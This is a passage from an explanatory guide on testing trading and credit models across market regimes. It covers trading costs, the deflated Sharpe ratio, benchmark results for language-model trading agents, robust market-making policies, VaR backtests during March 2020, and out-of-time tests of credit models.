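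A realistic simulation charges commission, the gap between buying and selling prices, the cost of borrowing shares to bet against them, and the effect of the order itself on the price. A common estimate of that last effect is

price impact = daily volatility × √(order size / average daily volume)

For a stock with 2% daily volatility, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.2%, and an order a quarter of that size moves it by about 0.1%. A strategy that works with $1 million may therefore fail with $100 million.

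Small trading costs add up when a model trades often. Le Grice charged 2.2 basis points per trade on a portfolio that could change every day. Replacing every position daily would cost 4.4 basis points a day to sell the old positions and buy the new ones, or about 11% of capital a year. Doubling the assumed cost would take another 11 percentage points off the annual return. Zhang therefore recommends that every study report its break-even cost, the cost at which the profit disappears.

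Costs can decide the result even for slower strategies. In *The Alpha Illusion* (2026), Ye and colleagues reran TradingAgents, a system of several language-model agents that play the roles in a trading firm, on five stocks over one year. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. According to Xu and colleagues, readers cannot reconstruct the calculation from the published figures, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

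### Cover several regimes

A short test can't distinguish a moderate edge from luck. A standard measure of how far a result stands above luck is the t-statistic, and for a Sharpe ratio it is roughly

t ≈ yearly Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of data to reach the conventional t-statistic threshold of about 2, because (2 / 0.6)² is 11.1. The median test in Zhang's audit was 12 months long, and a quarter of the tests covered six months or less.

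Testing on a long history is not enough, because it may contain only one or two crises. Wang's benchmark uses a crash and rebound (2020), a slow decline (2022) and a rising market (2026). A builder should choose contrasting periods like these before seeing any results and report each one separately. This requirement applied to 14 studies in Xu and colleagues' review, and at most six of them reported separate results for two or more defined regimes.

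### Count every variant tried

Suppose a builder tries 100 strategies, none of which has any real edge. Some will have done well by luck, and the builder will naturally notice the best one. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2014, corrects for this. It starts by calculating how good the best of N worthless strategies should look:

SR₀ = √V · [(1 − γ) · z(1 − 1/N) + γ · z(1 − 1/(N·e))]

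Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, γ is a constant of about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If a strategy has no edge, its measured yearly Sharpe ratio over five years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.447. For 100 strategies, z(0.99) is 2.33 and z(0.9963) is 2.68, so

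SR₀ = 0.447 × (0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68) = 1.13

In other words, the best of 100 worthless strategies should show a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 after five years. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Worthless strategies tried | Best expected over 1 year | Over 5 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
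| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 0.86 |

More data lowers the Sharpe ratio expected from luck much faster than testing more strategies raises it. With one year of data, the best of 25 worthless strategies should reach a Sharpe ratio of 2.0, which is also the median among the 13 papers in Zhang's audit that give one in the abstract or conclusion.

The second step estimates how likely it is that the chosen strategy really beats this bar:

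DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)/4 · SR²) ]

SR is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period (such as a day), SR₀ is the bar converted to the same period, T is the number of periods, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The skewness s is negative when the largest moves are mostly losses, and the kurtosis k is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common. For daily returns, the denominator is usually close to 1, so the expression in brackets is roughly the yearly Sharpe ratio minus the yearly bar, all multiplied by the square root of the number of years.

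If the best of the 100 strategies has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, the test statistic is (1.5 − 1.13) × √5 = 0.82 and the DSR is 0.79, well below the usual standard of 0.95. If the builder had tried only this one strategy, chosen in advance, the same result would have given a DSR above 0.999. After 100 trials, the best strategy needs a Sharpe ratio of about 1.87 to pass.

The formula for SR₀ assumes that every strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, that the trials are independent, and that their measured Sharpe ratios are roughly normally distributed. Using 1/√5 for the spread also assumes that one day's return does not help predict the next. If the 100 variants are near-copies of one another, the effective number of trials is below 100 and SR₀ is lower, but nobody has an exact way to count them. The formula also assumes that the five years are representative of the future, so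 it does not account for a change of market regime.

The number of trials depends on how the builder chose the final configuration. Xu and colleagues give the example of a builder who tests four prompts with three memory settings and runs each combination five times. Picking the best average over five runs means choosing among 12 configurations, while picking the best single run means choosing among 60 runs. Repeated runs of one configuration measure how much its results vary, but they do not correct for the search across configurations. Of the 23 papers in Zhang's audit that gave a trial count but no corrected result, 13 had counted only repeated runs.

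In one example of the correction, Gencay had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, compose 100 strategies for American shares using data from 2017–2021. The system automatically recorded all 102 trials. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 from holding all the shares. The bar was 1.21, slightly above the figure for worthless strategies because the trials varied more, and the DSR was 0.86. In 2022–2025 the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it returned 4.7% over the four years, compared with 40.8% from holding the shares.

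Gencay also estimated the probability of backtest overfitting. The method cuts the design period into 16 blocks, finds the best strategy on half of them, and checks where it ranks on the other half, repeating this for every way of choosing the halves. The probability is the share of cases in which the winner ranks below the median. In a search over 39 exchange-traded funds it was 0.80, and the winning strategy later lost money. In the search over shares it was only 0.01, yet that strategy collapsed too. It had stayed ahead of the other candidates, most of which were losing money. A builder therefore needs the held-out test as well.

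### Compare with simple exposure to the market

A strategy that holds shares will usually make money when shares rise. To separate this from skill, analysts fit the equation

strategy return − risk-free rate = α + β · (market return − risk-free rate) + noise

Beta (β) is the strategy's exposure to the market, and alpha (α) is the average return that the exposure does not explain. Suppose the market returns 20% above the risk-free rate and a strategy with a beta of 0.7 returns 14% above it. The alpha is zero, and the owner could have matched the strategy by putting 70% of the money in an index fund and the rest in cash. Low exposure can also look like skill when the market falls. In 2022, a fund tracking the S&P 500 lost 18.6%, so an agent that kept half its money in the fund and half in cash would have lost about half as much without any skill at choosing investments.

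Holding certain kinds of stock can also look like skill, so Wang's version adds the returns of small companies, growth companies and stocks that had recently done well to the equation. Wang also replaced each stock an agent traded with a random stock from the same industry on the same day, 1,000 times over. An agent with no skill at picking stocks should perform about as well as the middle of these random results. A positive return alone is weak evidence of skill, since one of Gencay's control portfolios gained 23% over nine years with random holdings.

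### FINSABER: a longer and wider test of published agents

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, applied several of these steps to agents that other researchers had reported as successful. Their test, FINSABER, uses share prices, news and company filings from 2000 to 2024, along with historical lists of S&P 500 members, including companies that later left the exchange. They compared FinMem and FinAgent, which adds tools and chart reading, with simple trading rules, statistical forecasts, and buying and holding.

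One study first reran FinMem on four well-known stocks over the six months for which the original study had reported success, October 2022 to April 2023. For Tesla, the original reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 and a return of 62%. The rerun gave 0.93 and 20% with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and 0.40 and 5% with the larger GPT-4o. The original study omitted details such as the exact trading costs, so the rerun may not match its setup. Still, a result that falls by about two-thirds or more when someone else runs it is a poor basis for investing. Both reruns beat holding Tesla, which lost 20% over the period, but holding Microsoft did better than either rerun on that stock.

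Li and colleagues then tested the agents from 2004 to 2024 on more than 100 stocks. A selection rule picked new stocks for each period, and each strategy traded them one at a time. When the rule picked five stocks at random, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, FinAgent 0.09 and FinMem −0.25. When it picked recent winners, the figures were 0.38, 0.10 and 0.03. FinAgent had the highest yearly return in the second test, 14.0%, but took much more risk than the best statistical forecast, which returned 13.3% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.54. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha in the settings where the researchers measured it. FinMem also traded far too often, paying five to nine times as much in commissions as FinAgent, relative to its size.

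To compare regimes, they classed a year as a bull market if the S&P 500 rose by at least 20% and as a bear market if it fell by at least 20%. The average Sharpe ratios were:

| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The agents held too little when prices rose and too much when prices fell. The result for bull years is more reliable, because the result for bear years probably rests on 2008 alone. The index also fell in 2022, but by about 19%, which just misses the cut-off for a bear year.

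The models' training data may have covered much of this period, which would have helped them, but they still did worse than simple strategies. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, so FINSABER's results can't establish what current models can do.

### What tests with current models find

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, came out in late 2026 and tests newer models. It shows them each headline only after the minute it was published, fills orders at the next morning's opening price with realistic costs, and runs every period both with real names and with names and dates hidden. Six models from four companies, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 91 runs.

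None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and exposure to the market and to types of stock accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. A single year-long run is a weak test, because its alpha would need to be about 14% a year to stand out from chance. The average alpha over all the runs, which is stronger evidence, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, leaving little room for a positive alpha. The trades also did about as well as random ones, ranking at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from no skill.

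In the 2026 rally, the models' average returns with names hidden ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, compared with 12.1% for the S&P 500 fund and 19.0% for a simple trend-following rule. All six models lost less than the fund in 2022, but only because they held less stock. In the 2020 crash, they sold late and were even slower to buy back. Their portfolios were 69% in shares at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

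The agents also got little from the news. Those that traded regularly preferred stocks with good headlines, but when Wang withheld headlines from two of the models, their returns barely changed (by −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7). By the time the agents could trade on the news, prices had mostly adjusted to it.

Rankings of such agents deserve caution. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices, ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

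Gencay's tests gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 5 composed 100 strategies in the same setup as GPT-4.1, and the Sharpe ratio of its best one fell from 0.44 in the design period to −0.33 afterwards.

Wang tested small and mid-size models on only the largest American companies, using one general prompt and making one decision a week. A vendor's strongest model with better tools might do better, and the results don't apply to small companies, whose prices react more slowly to news.

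### Choosing settings across several regimes at once

Every learned model has settings that the builder fixes before training, such as how many questions a decision tree may ask. Builders often choose the settings that worked best in one recent period, which may suit only that regime. Le Grice chose them across 2022, 2023 and 2024 together, a bear market, a recovery and a strong bull market. Each candidate received the score

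0.4 × (average return / 15%) + 0.4 × (average Sharpe ratio / 1.5) − 0.2 × (average drawdown / 10%) − penalties

A candidate that meets all three targets scores 0.6. A 15% loss in its worst year lowers the score by 1.5 points, so one bad regime outweighs good results in the other two. The method affects only which settings are chosen, so training is unchanged.

Le Grice applied it to five types of model that ranked the stocks of about 300 large American companies each day, bought the most promising and bet against the least promising. The best result came from combining XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, with TabNet, a neural network for tables of data. In 2025, the untouched year, the combination returned 51% after costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.44 and a drawdown of 7.8%. Its beta was close to zero and its alpha was significant (p = 0.011).

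This is a good result from a careful design, but it probably overstates the strategy's advantage. In the three years used to choose the settings, the same combination's Sharpe ratios were 0.22, 0.08 and 1.32. Strategies usually do worse on new data than on the data used to select them, so the jump to 2.44 suggests that 2025 was an unusually favourable year. Le Grice also dropped companies with missing prices, which can bring back survivorship bias. When Le Grice added random noise equal to a fifth of each input's normal variation, the return fell to 2.7%.

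It is also hard to attribute the results to how the settings were chosen, because all five types of model went through the same procedure and one of them, logistic regression, still lost 5.7% in 2025. A direct test would choose the same model's settings once on data from one market regime and once on data from three, then compare the results.

### Where a system may add value

Failing these tests doesn't prove that a strategy has no edge. In Gencay's longer test, a strategy that follows price trends across many markets, which earlier research supports, gained 55% over nine years, but the result was not statistically significant (a t-statistic of about 1.5). A firm that makes thousands of trades a day can collect enough evidence in months, while a fund that trades monthly may need decades. Simply holding the S&P 500 or a broad mix of funds did pass the same tests.

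Some signals seem to be real but too weak to be profitable in the form tested. GPT-5.6 Luna's rating of how positive each headline was had a weak but statistically significant link with the next day's return, even when the test used correct publication times. The highest-rated stocks changed so often that a trading cost of 2.7 basis points each way would have eliminated the profit. Some profit might remain for a trader with lower costs, or with a version of the signal that changes more slowly.

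Language models may be more useful as one part of a trading system than as the whole of it. *The Alpha Illusion*, as summarised by harbourfrontquant in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, recommends a design in which the language model extracts information from news and company filings, a separate statistical model makes the forecast, and other components set position sizes and place orders. The builder can then test each part separately and use a forecasting model whose training data they control.

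Wang's agents also followed instructions well. When told to keep 30% in cash if the market looked uncertain or weak, GPT-5.6 Luna cut its share in stocks by 30 percentage points in all six comparisons, and its drawdown fell by 9 points. But the benefit depends on market conditions. A rule to keep 50% in cash at all times raised the return by 24 points in 2022 and lowered it by 25 points in 2020, when the market rebounded.

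## Preparing a trading system for a regime it has not seen

A backtest covers only the regimes in the historical data, and a builder whose backtest reveals a weakness still has to decide what to change. The main options are to train the system on simulated regime changes, optimise it against a worst case, have it detect the regime and adjust, or use a simpler model. With any of these, the system will eventually face conditions nobody prepared it for, so it also needs limits on how much it can lose.

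Two studies from 2026 test the first two options on market making, a business in which conditions can change within minutes.

### How one-sided order flow hurts a market maker

A market maker continuously offers to buy a security at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Suppose a firm bids $99.99 for a share and offers to sell at $100.01. Once a seller and a buyer have both accepted, the firm has earned two cents a share and holds nothing. The two-cent gap is the spread, and whatever the firm holds between trades is its inventory.

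This works as long as buyers and sellers arrive in roughly equal numbers. If sellers keep coming, the firm keeps buying while the price falls. If it ends up with 800 shares and the price is 50 cents below its average purchase price, it has lost $400, which is what it earns from buying and selling 20,000 shares. Runs like this occur in real markets, partly because large investors split big orders into many small ones.

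A policy (a learned rule for choosing the next action) trained on balanced flow learns to shift its quotes only a little as inventory grows, because in training, buyers usually soon turned up when the firm had bought too much. Under one-sided flow, waiting makes the position larger until the firm reaches its inventory limit. The firm then has to stop bidding, so it earns almost no spread while it holds the largest losing position it is allowed.

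### Training on simulated regime switches

Moret and Lillo (2026) measured this in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, using a simulated order book, the exchange's list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. Each order that trades immediately is a buy with probability p, and balanced flow means p = 0.5. Their first algorithm learned in a balanced market through reinforcement learning, or trial and error. Its reward was the gain on each trade minus a penalty that grew with the square of its inventory, and it could hold at most eight units in either direction.

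In a balanced market, where p is 0.5, this algorithm earned more than a standard market-making formula at similar levels of risk. It also stayed profitable over a slightly wider range of fixed values of p, from about 0.40 to 0.60, while the formula lost money on average outside about 0.42 to 0.58.

Moret and Lillo then let p change from one regime to the next. Each regime lasted about 60 immediate orders on average and had a p chosen at random between 0.2 and 0.8. The algorithm could not observe p, and it repeatedly hit its inventory limit and lost money.

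They trained a second algorithm from scratch in the switching market, with the same reward and the same choice of quotes. It also received new inputs. One was a running estimate, based on the orders so far, of the current share of buys and of how long the regime had lasted. Another compared how close its own two quotes were to the front of their queues, which indicates which one is likely to trade next. The results below are averages over 100 simulated episodes, as a percentage of the first algorithm's average profit in a balanced market:

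| Algorithm and market | Average profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| First algorithm, balanced flow | 100 | 10 |
| First algorithm, switching flow | −39 | 34 |
| Second algorithm, switching flow | 37 | 11 |

The second algorithm recovered a little over half of the lost profit. One-sided flow is harder for any market maker, so the remaining gap is not necessarily a fault in the algorithm.

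The algorithm also stayed profitable when regimes lasted anywhere from 15 to 240 orders on average, although it had trained only on 60. Its average profit fell by 6% when those lengths were mixed at random, and by 16% when buying or selling pressure also tended to continue from one regime to the next. Moret and Lillo then trained a copy of the algorithm further, running it more often on the scenarios where it had done worst. Average profit rose by about 14% in the test with random lengths and 17% in the test that added continuing pressure, and the standard deviation fell by about a quarter. Some of that gain came from extra practice on varied scenarios. Focusing on the worst scenarios added 9% and 7% compared with further training that sampled all scenarios evenly, but that comparison rests on a single training run.

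The main argument for simulated training is that the builder can produce as many crises as needed, including kinds that have never happened. Poudel proved that no method can learn how a crisis behaves from calm data alone, and a simulator gets around that limit only by assuming what a crisis looks like. In Moret and Lillo's study, the training and test regimes came from the same family, with p always between 0.2 and 0.8. The simulated traders placed orders at random and never reacted to the market maker, and the profits leave out fees. Moret and Lillo also changed the training and the inputs together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

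A builder should first try an easier fix, which is to train with a larger inventory penalty. When Moret and Lillo made the penalty five times as large for the first algorithm, switching flow did less damage, though it still did some.

### Training against a worst case

Robust optimisation starts from a model of the market fitted to past data and treats it as only roughly right. The builder looks for the policy that solves

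maximise over policies: the minimum, over all markets P within distance ε of the fitted model, of E_P[profit − inventory penalty]

E_P is the average outcome if the market behaves according to P, and ε sets how wrong the fitted model might be. In practice, the training program takes the model's predictions for the next minute, generates many altered versions, and gives more weight to those in which the policy does badly. Unlike simulated regime switches, this method doesn't require the builder to describe a crisis, but the builder must choose ε, and the method doesn't protect against a crisis further than ε from the fitted model.

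Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, applied the method to market making in four American stocks. Apple and Tesla trade constantly. In 2020 they averaged about 56 and 34 buy orders a minute, compared with about 6 for Twilio, a software company, and fewer than 3 for McCormick, which makes spices. The researchers trained policies on 144 days of 2019 and chose settings on the 48 trading days up to 28 February 2020. They then tested on the next 48 days, which include the Covid crash. One robust version used the settings with the highest profit in the selection period, and the other used the settings with the highest Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratios in the test, with the change in average profit from the ordinary policy in brackets, were:

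| Stock | Ordinary learned policy | Robust, chosen on profit | Robust, chosen on Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1.87 | 4.55 (+12%) | 5.52 (−51%) |
| Tesla | 1.57 | 2.41 (+11%) | 3.95 (−23%) |
| Twilio | −0.08 | 0.43 (loss became a profit) | −0.27 (loss doubled) |
| McCormick | −0.73 | −0.74 (loss 9% smaller) | −0.79 (loss 8% larger) |

The rise from 1.87 to 5.52 is for Apple alone, and the policy that achieved it cut profit by half. For a firm with a fixed amount of capital, the 4.55 version is probably better. Twilio's results depended on how the researchers chose the settings, and McCormick's hardly changed.

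The probable reason is that, on the real data, the robust policies differed from the ordinary policy mainly by offering to trade smaller quantities, especially near the close. A cautious market maker still gets enough trades to work off its inventory in a busy stock, but it may not when there are fewer than three buy orders a minute. An older formula that barely traded lost less than 1% as much on McCormick as the ordinary learned policy did, which suggests that the best preparation for a thinly traded stock may be to quote very little.

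The 2020 test is also a weaker test of regime change than it seems, because the ordinary policy did not fail in the crash. Its Sharpe ratio on Apple rose from 0.58 in late 2019 to 1.87 in the crash. Robust training also helped in 2019, when it raised Apple's ratio to 1.52 or 1.40, so much of its benefit may come from general caution that helps in both periods.

The most important limitation is how the test decides which quotes lead to trades. Chen and colleagues used a formula that depends only on how far the quote is from the market price. Their model has no better-informed traders, who buy from a market maker just before the price rises. In their simulations, unusually heavy buying or selling increased the ordinary policy's profit by 37–40%, because more orders arrived without moving the price. In Moret and Lillo's order book, incoming orders use up the offers and move the price, and persistent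 one-sided flow causes losses. Anyone relying on a simulator should therefore check whether heavy buying in it raises the price.

Even so, the robust policy held much less inventory in those simulations. Under heavy selling, it ended the day with an average position of 53, compared with 125 for the ordinary policy. Its quotes were also slightly narrower.

### Detecting the regime and conditioning on it

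A system can also estimate which regime it is in and change its behaviour to match, as Moret and Lillo's second algorithm does. The argument is that such a system can be cautious when it needs to be and trade normally the rest of the time, whereas a robust policy's caution costs money every day.

A trading system can take too long to detect a new regime. When the share of buys moves from 50% to 65%, a typical departure in Moret and Lillo's simulation, each new order is only weak evidence of the change. On average it takes about 66 orders before the data favour the new regime by 20 to 1, and the average regime lasted only 60. A system that waits for near-certainty will therefore miss many regimes entirely, although a move to 80% takes only about 16 orders to detect. The system does better to adjust gradually as the evidence builds up. The same calculation applies to a fund that trades monthly,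 with months in place of orders, and false alarms also do harm.

Another version skips the estimate and switches between policies according to recent results. Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, trained four market-making policies in simulated markets with zero, one, five and seven competing market makers. At regular intervals, each policy trades for a short trial. The program raises the winner's score if it had predicted that policy would win, and lowers it otherwise. It then divides the trading time until the next trial among the policies in proportion to their scores. All scores shrink a little at each trial, so old results gradually stop counting.

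This method doesn't require defining a regime, but the firm pays for the trials because even the worst policy has to trade. The method can only choose among the policies it has. Adding one for the harshest conditions may not help, because the policy trained against seven competitors struggled to learn a good strategy. Training should probably mix harsh conditions with others.

A builder might instead give the system more information and let it learn when to use it. Yang (2026), in *When Valid Signals Fail*, tried this with news. A language model read each day's articles and company filings for a stock and scored them for sentiment, importance, novelty and how far they conflicted. A separate policy, trained on 2023–2024, used those scores along with prices to trade 21 securities, nearly all of them large American companies. Yang compared it with policies that received prices alone, or prices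 and economic indicators such as the VIX and the ten-year Treasury yield. The first half of 2025 contained a shock from new tariffs, and the second half was calmer. The average Sharpe ratios over five training runs were:

| Inputs | First half of 2025 (shock) | Second half of 2025 (calmer) |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Prices and news scores | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| Prices and economic indicators | −0.01 | 1.10 |
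| All of these | −0.27 | 1.04 |

Yang concludes that valid signals stopped helping when the regime changed. The pattern fits that explanation, but the evidence is weak. None of the differences Yang tested was statistically significant. In the first half, runs that differed only in their random seed gave ratios with a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the inputs. In the second half, a fund holding the S&P 500 beat all four policies, with a ratio of 1.76.

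The signals may also have been weaker than the title suggests. In the training years, the rank correlation between each score and the next five days' returns was between 0.01 and 0.04, and only one of the four was clearly different from zero. Yang tuned the language model's instructions on data from January 2025. In February, the one later month with published results, the tuned version's scores had a slightly negative relationship with returns. The language model was released in mid-2025, so its own training data may have included information about the policy's training years (leakage). If so, the policy would have learned to rely on scores that were more accurate in training than they could be afterwards.

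Correlation with returns is not enough reason to add an input. The builder should train the policy several times with the input and several times without it, then compare the results in a calm period and a stressed one.

### Using a simpler model

A simpler model has fewer settings to fit to one regime's peculiarities, and a person can see why it traded. Souza (2026), in *Performance-Driven Causal Signal Engineering for Financial Markets under Non-Stationarity*, describes one such system. It averages four standard indicators of price and volume, each rescaled by its own recent history, and adds a term for how fast the average is changing. It buys when the result rises above a threshold and sells when the result falls below the negative of that threshold. The gap between the two prevents constant switching. At regular intervals, the system picks the settings that worked best on recent data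 and uses them for the next period.

Re-selecting settings lets a simple rule follow slow changes but not sudden ones, and the refitting that Lucas discussed has the same limit. Souza tested the rule on one-minute cryptocurrency prices without including trading costs, and calls the results an upper bound on what the rule could achieve.

A simple model is a sensible default for a slow strategy with little data, and the benchmark that more elaborate methods should have to beat. Simple strategies did better in Li and colleagues' long test of published trading agents. In Yang's test, the policy with the fewest inputs did about as well as any in the shock, but worst in the calm period. The builder of a simple model still has to write down what it assumes. In Moret and Lillo's tests, the standard market-making formula lost money at smaller imbalances than the learned algorithm did. The formula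 is simple because it assumes balanced flow, and that assumption failed.

### Loss limits and the VaR backtest

None of these methods covers every regime, so firms also cap losses directly, often with a limit on Value at Risk (VaR). If a desk's limit is $10 million and its one-day VaR at the 1% level is 2% of the value of its holdings, it can hold up to $500 million. This only works if the VaR estimate is roughly right, and banks have a standard test for that.

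The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, introduced the test in 1996. The bank compares each day's loss with that day's VaR at the 99% level (the same thing as the 1% level above) over the last 250 trading days. A day on which the loss is larger is called an exception. A correct model should have 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 of them. The Committee sorts the results into three zones, and each has a multiplier that feeds into the bank's required capital. The last two columns give the chance of landing in each zone if exceptions are independent:

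| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | If the model is correct | If losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.40–3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

A red result is almost proof that something is wrong, but a green one is only weak evidence that the model is sound, because a model that produces exceptions at twice the proper rate still has a 44% chance of passing.

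The 1996 formula sets required capital at the larger of yesterday's VaR and the multiplier times the average VaR over the last 60 days, with VaR measured for ten-day losses. If the average is $10 million, a bank in the green zone needs $30 million. If a crisis then doubles the average VaR and pushes the bank into the red zone, it needs $80 million. The multiplier alone would have raised the requirement by a third, and the rest of the increase comes from the higher VaR. After the 2008 crisis, the Committee added a separate charge based on a year of severe stress, which changes less from month to month. Its newer standards base capital on a different measure of loss but keep the VaR backtest and its zones. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2, again an increase of a third.

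### March 2020

The Covid crash shows how a regime change affects this test. The S&P 500's daily volatility was about 0.8% in 2019. A model that assumed a normal distribution with that volatility would have put the 99% VaR of an index fund at about 1.9% of its value. In March 2020, the index fell by more than that on ten days, including a 12% drop on 16 March. A bank that held the fund and used this model would have gone from the green zone to the red zone in one month.

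Real banks hedge many of their positions and update their VaR every day, so few models were this crude. But many banks estimate VaR from the last year or more of daily moves and give each day equal weight. With 250 days, the 99% VaR is roughly the third-worst loss in the window, so one terrible day barely changes the estimate and it takes about three to move it much. Many large banks recorded several exceptions, days when losses exceeded VaR, within weeks.

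Under the normal rules, those exceptions would have raised capital requirements during the crisis. European supervisors prevented much of the increase. In late March 2020, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the effect of new exceptions by holding less capital against risks their VaR models left out. In April, the European Central Bank announced that it would temporarily lower the part of the multiplier that it sets. In June, the European Union changed its law so that supervisors could let banks exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not come from flaws in the model.

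Not raising banks' capital requirements was a reasonable response to a shock that hit every bank at once, because higher requirements would have given banks a reason to sell. It also weakened the test of their models when the results would have been most informative. A model that can't adapt to a crisis within a few weeks has a flaw, even if almost every other bank's model has it too, so the legal distinction between a bad model and a bad market is hard to apply.

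### Methods that adjust their own error rate

Conformal prediction is a way of putting a reliable range around any model's forecasts. For a 99% range, it finds a size that 99% of the model's past errors stayed within and assumes that future errors will be similar. That assumption fails when the regime changes. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version in 2021, which changes the error rate it aims for after each outcome. For VaR at the 1% level, the rule is

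a(t+1) = a(t) + γ · (0.01 − breach(t))

where a(t) is the error rate used on day t, breach(t) is 1 if the loss exceeded VaR that day and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. After a breach, a(t) falls and the next VaR is larger. After a quiet day, it rises slightly.

The method is attractive because its guarantee needs no assumption about the market. Over T days, the share of days with a breach differs from 1% by at most about 1/(γT). At the 1% level, though, this bound is too loose to be of much use over any practical period. With γ = 0.005, it is 80 percentage points after one year, and reducing it to half a point takes about 160 years of daily data.

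The rule can also break down in a crisis. Starting from a(t) = 0.01, three breaches in quick succession push the error rate below zero. Only an infinite VaR satisfies a negative error rate, and it takes about 97 quiet days for the rate to become positive again. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of individual stocks with a 90% target. The share of outcomes inside its range stayed close to 90%, while the share inside a fixed range drifted. A 90% target produces ten times as many breaches to learn from as a 99% one, so that result doesn't carry over directly to VaR.

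A variant avoids the infinite VaR by adjusting the VaR itself, for example by adding about 0.5% of the portfolio's value after each breach and subtracting 0.005% after each day without one. Starting at 1.9% at the beginning of March 2020, this rule would have had seven breaches on the S&P 500 that month, compared with ten for the fixed estimate. Seven is still far more than the 0.2 expected in a month, and no rule that adjusts only after breaches can prevent the first few.

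### Why limits that tighten in a crisis can force selling

A more responsive VaR also makes a VaR limit force larger sales when markets fall. Under the rule above, VaR would have reached 5.3% by 23 March. A fund with a $10 million limit that started the month with $526 million in the index would have had to cut its holding to $188 million. The index hit its low that day and rose 9.4% the next. The limit would have reduced the fund's losses in the second half of the fall but kept it out of most of the rebound. If many firms have similar limits, their sales also push prices down further.

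A slower limit causes less selling but leaves the fund more exposed if the fall continues, and nobody knows in advance which effect will matter more. Setting a floor for the VaR estimate based on a past crisis, and keeping it in calm periods too, partly solves this. With a floor of 3.5%, the same fund would have started March with $286 million and had to sell $98 million by the 23rd, rather than $338 million. However, it would have held 46% less in every calm month before the crash.

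## Testing and correcting a credit model across economic conditions

A credit model is harder to test than a trading model because defaults arrive slowly and lenders don't see whether refused applicants would have repaid. The newest loans with complete outcomes are at least a year old, so the test reflects an earlier economy. It also covers only people whom an earlier model or a loan officer approved. If the lender later relaxes its standards, the new model will score people unlike anyone in the test data. Statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes from approved borrowers who resemble the refused ones, a method called reject inference. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have repaid equally often, but a loan officer may have refused someone for a good reason that does not appear on the application form.

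### Testing by year of lending

An out-of-time test of a credit model imitates a lender that rebuilds its model every year. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), each model is trained on all earlier years of loans and tested on the following year's. A careful builder also leaves out of the training data any loans whose outcomes were still incomplete on the day the model would have gone into use. If the lender counts defaults over twelve months, a model that goes into use in January 2024 can be trained on loans made up to the end of 2022. Adding all the 2023 loans would train it on defaults that had not happened yet, which is a form of leakage.

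The builder should report each year of lending separately, because pooling years can make a model look better at ranking applicants than it is. Suppose a lender has 10,000 borrowers in each of two years, and 5% default in the first group and 8% in the second. A model that gives everyone the same score within a year, but a higher score in the second year, can't distinguish between applicants from the same year. Its AUC over both years combined is still 0.56, above the 0.5 expected from random scores.

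### The same ranking with larger losses

If each of those loans is for $10,000 and the lender loses 70% of the balance on a default, the 500 defaults in the first year cost $3.5 million. The 800 defaults in the second year cost $5.6 million, or $2.1 million more.

The ranking of borrowers does not have to change. In the table, the model sorts borrowers into three groups and predicts the first year correctly. The lender earns $1,200 on each repaid loan after funding and staff costs.

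| Group | Loans | Predicted default rate | Default rate in the second year | Expected profit per loan | Actual profit per loan in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5,000 | 2.0% | 3.3% | $1,036 | $927 |
| Medium risk | 3,000 | 5.0% | 8.2% | $790 | $531 |
| High risk | 2,000 | 12.5% | 19.4% | $175 | −$393 |

The AUC is 0.705 in both years, so someone who checked only the AUC would see nothing wrong, even though the lender keeps approving the high-risk group and loses about $790,000 on it. The builder therefore has to report calibration separately, preferably for each group as well as for the whole portfolio.

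### Shifting the log-odds

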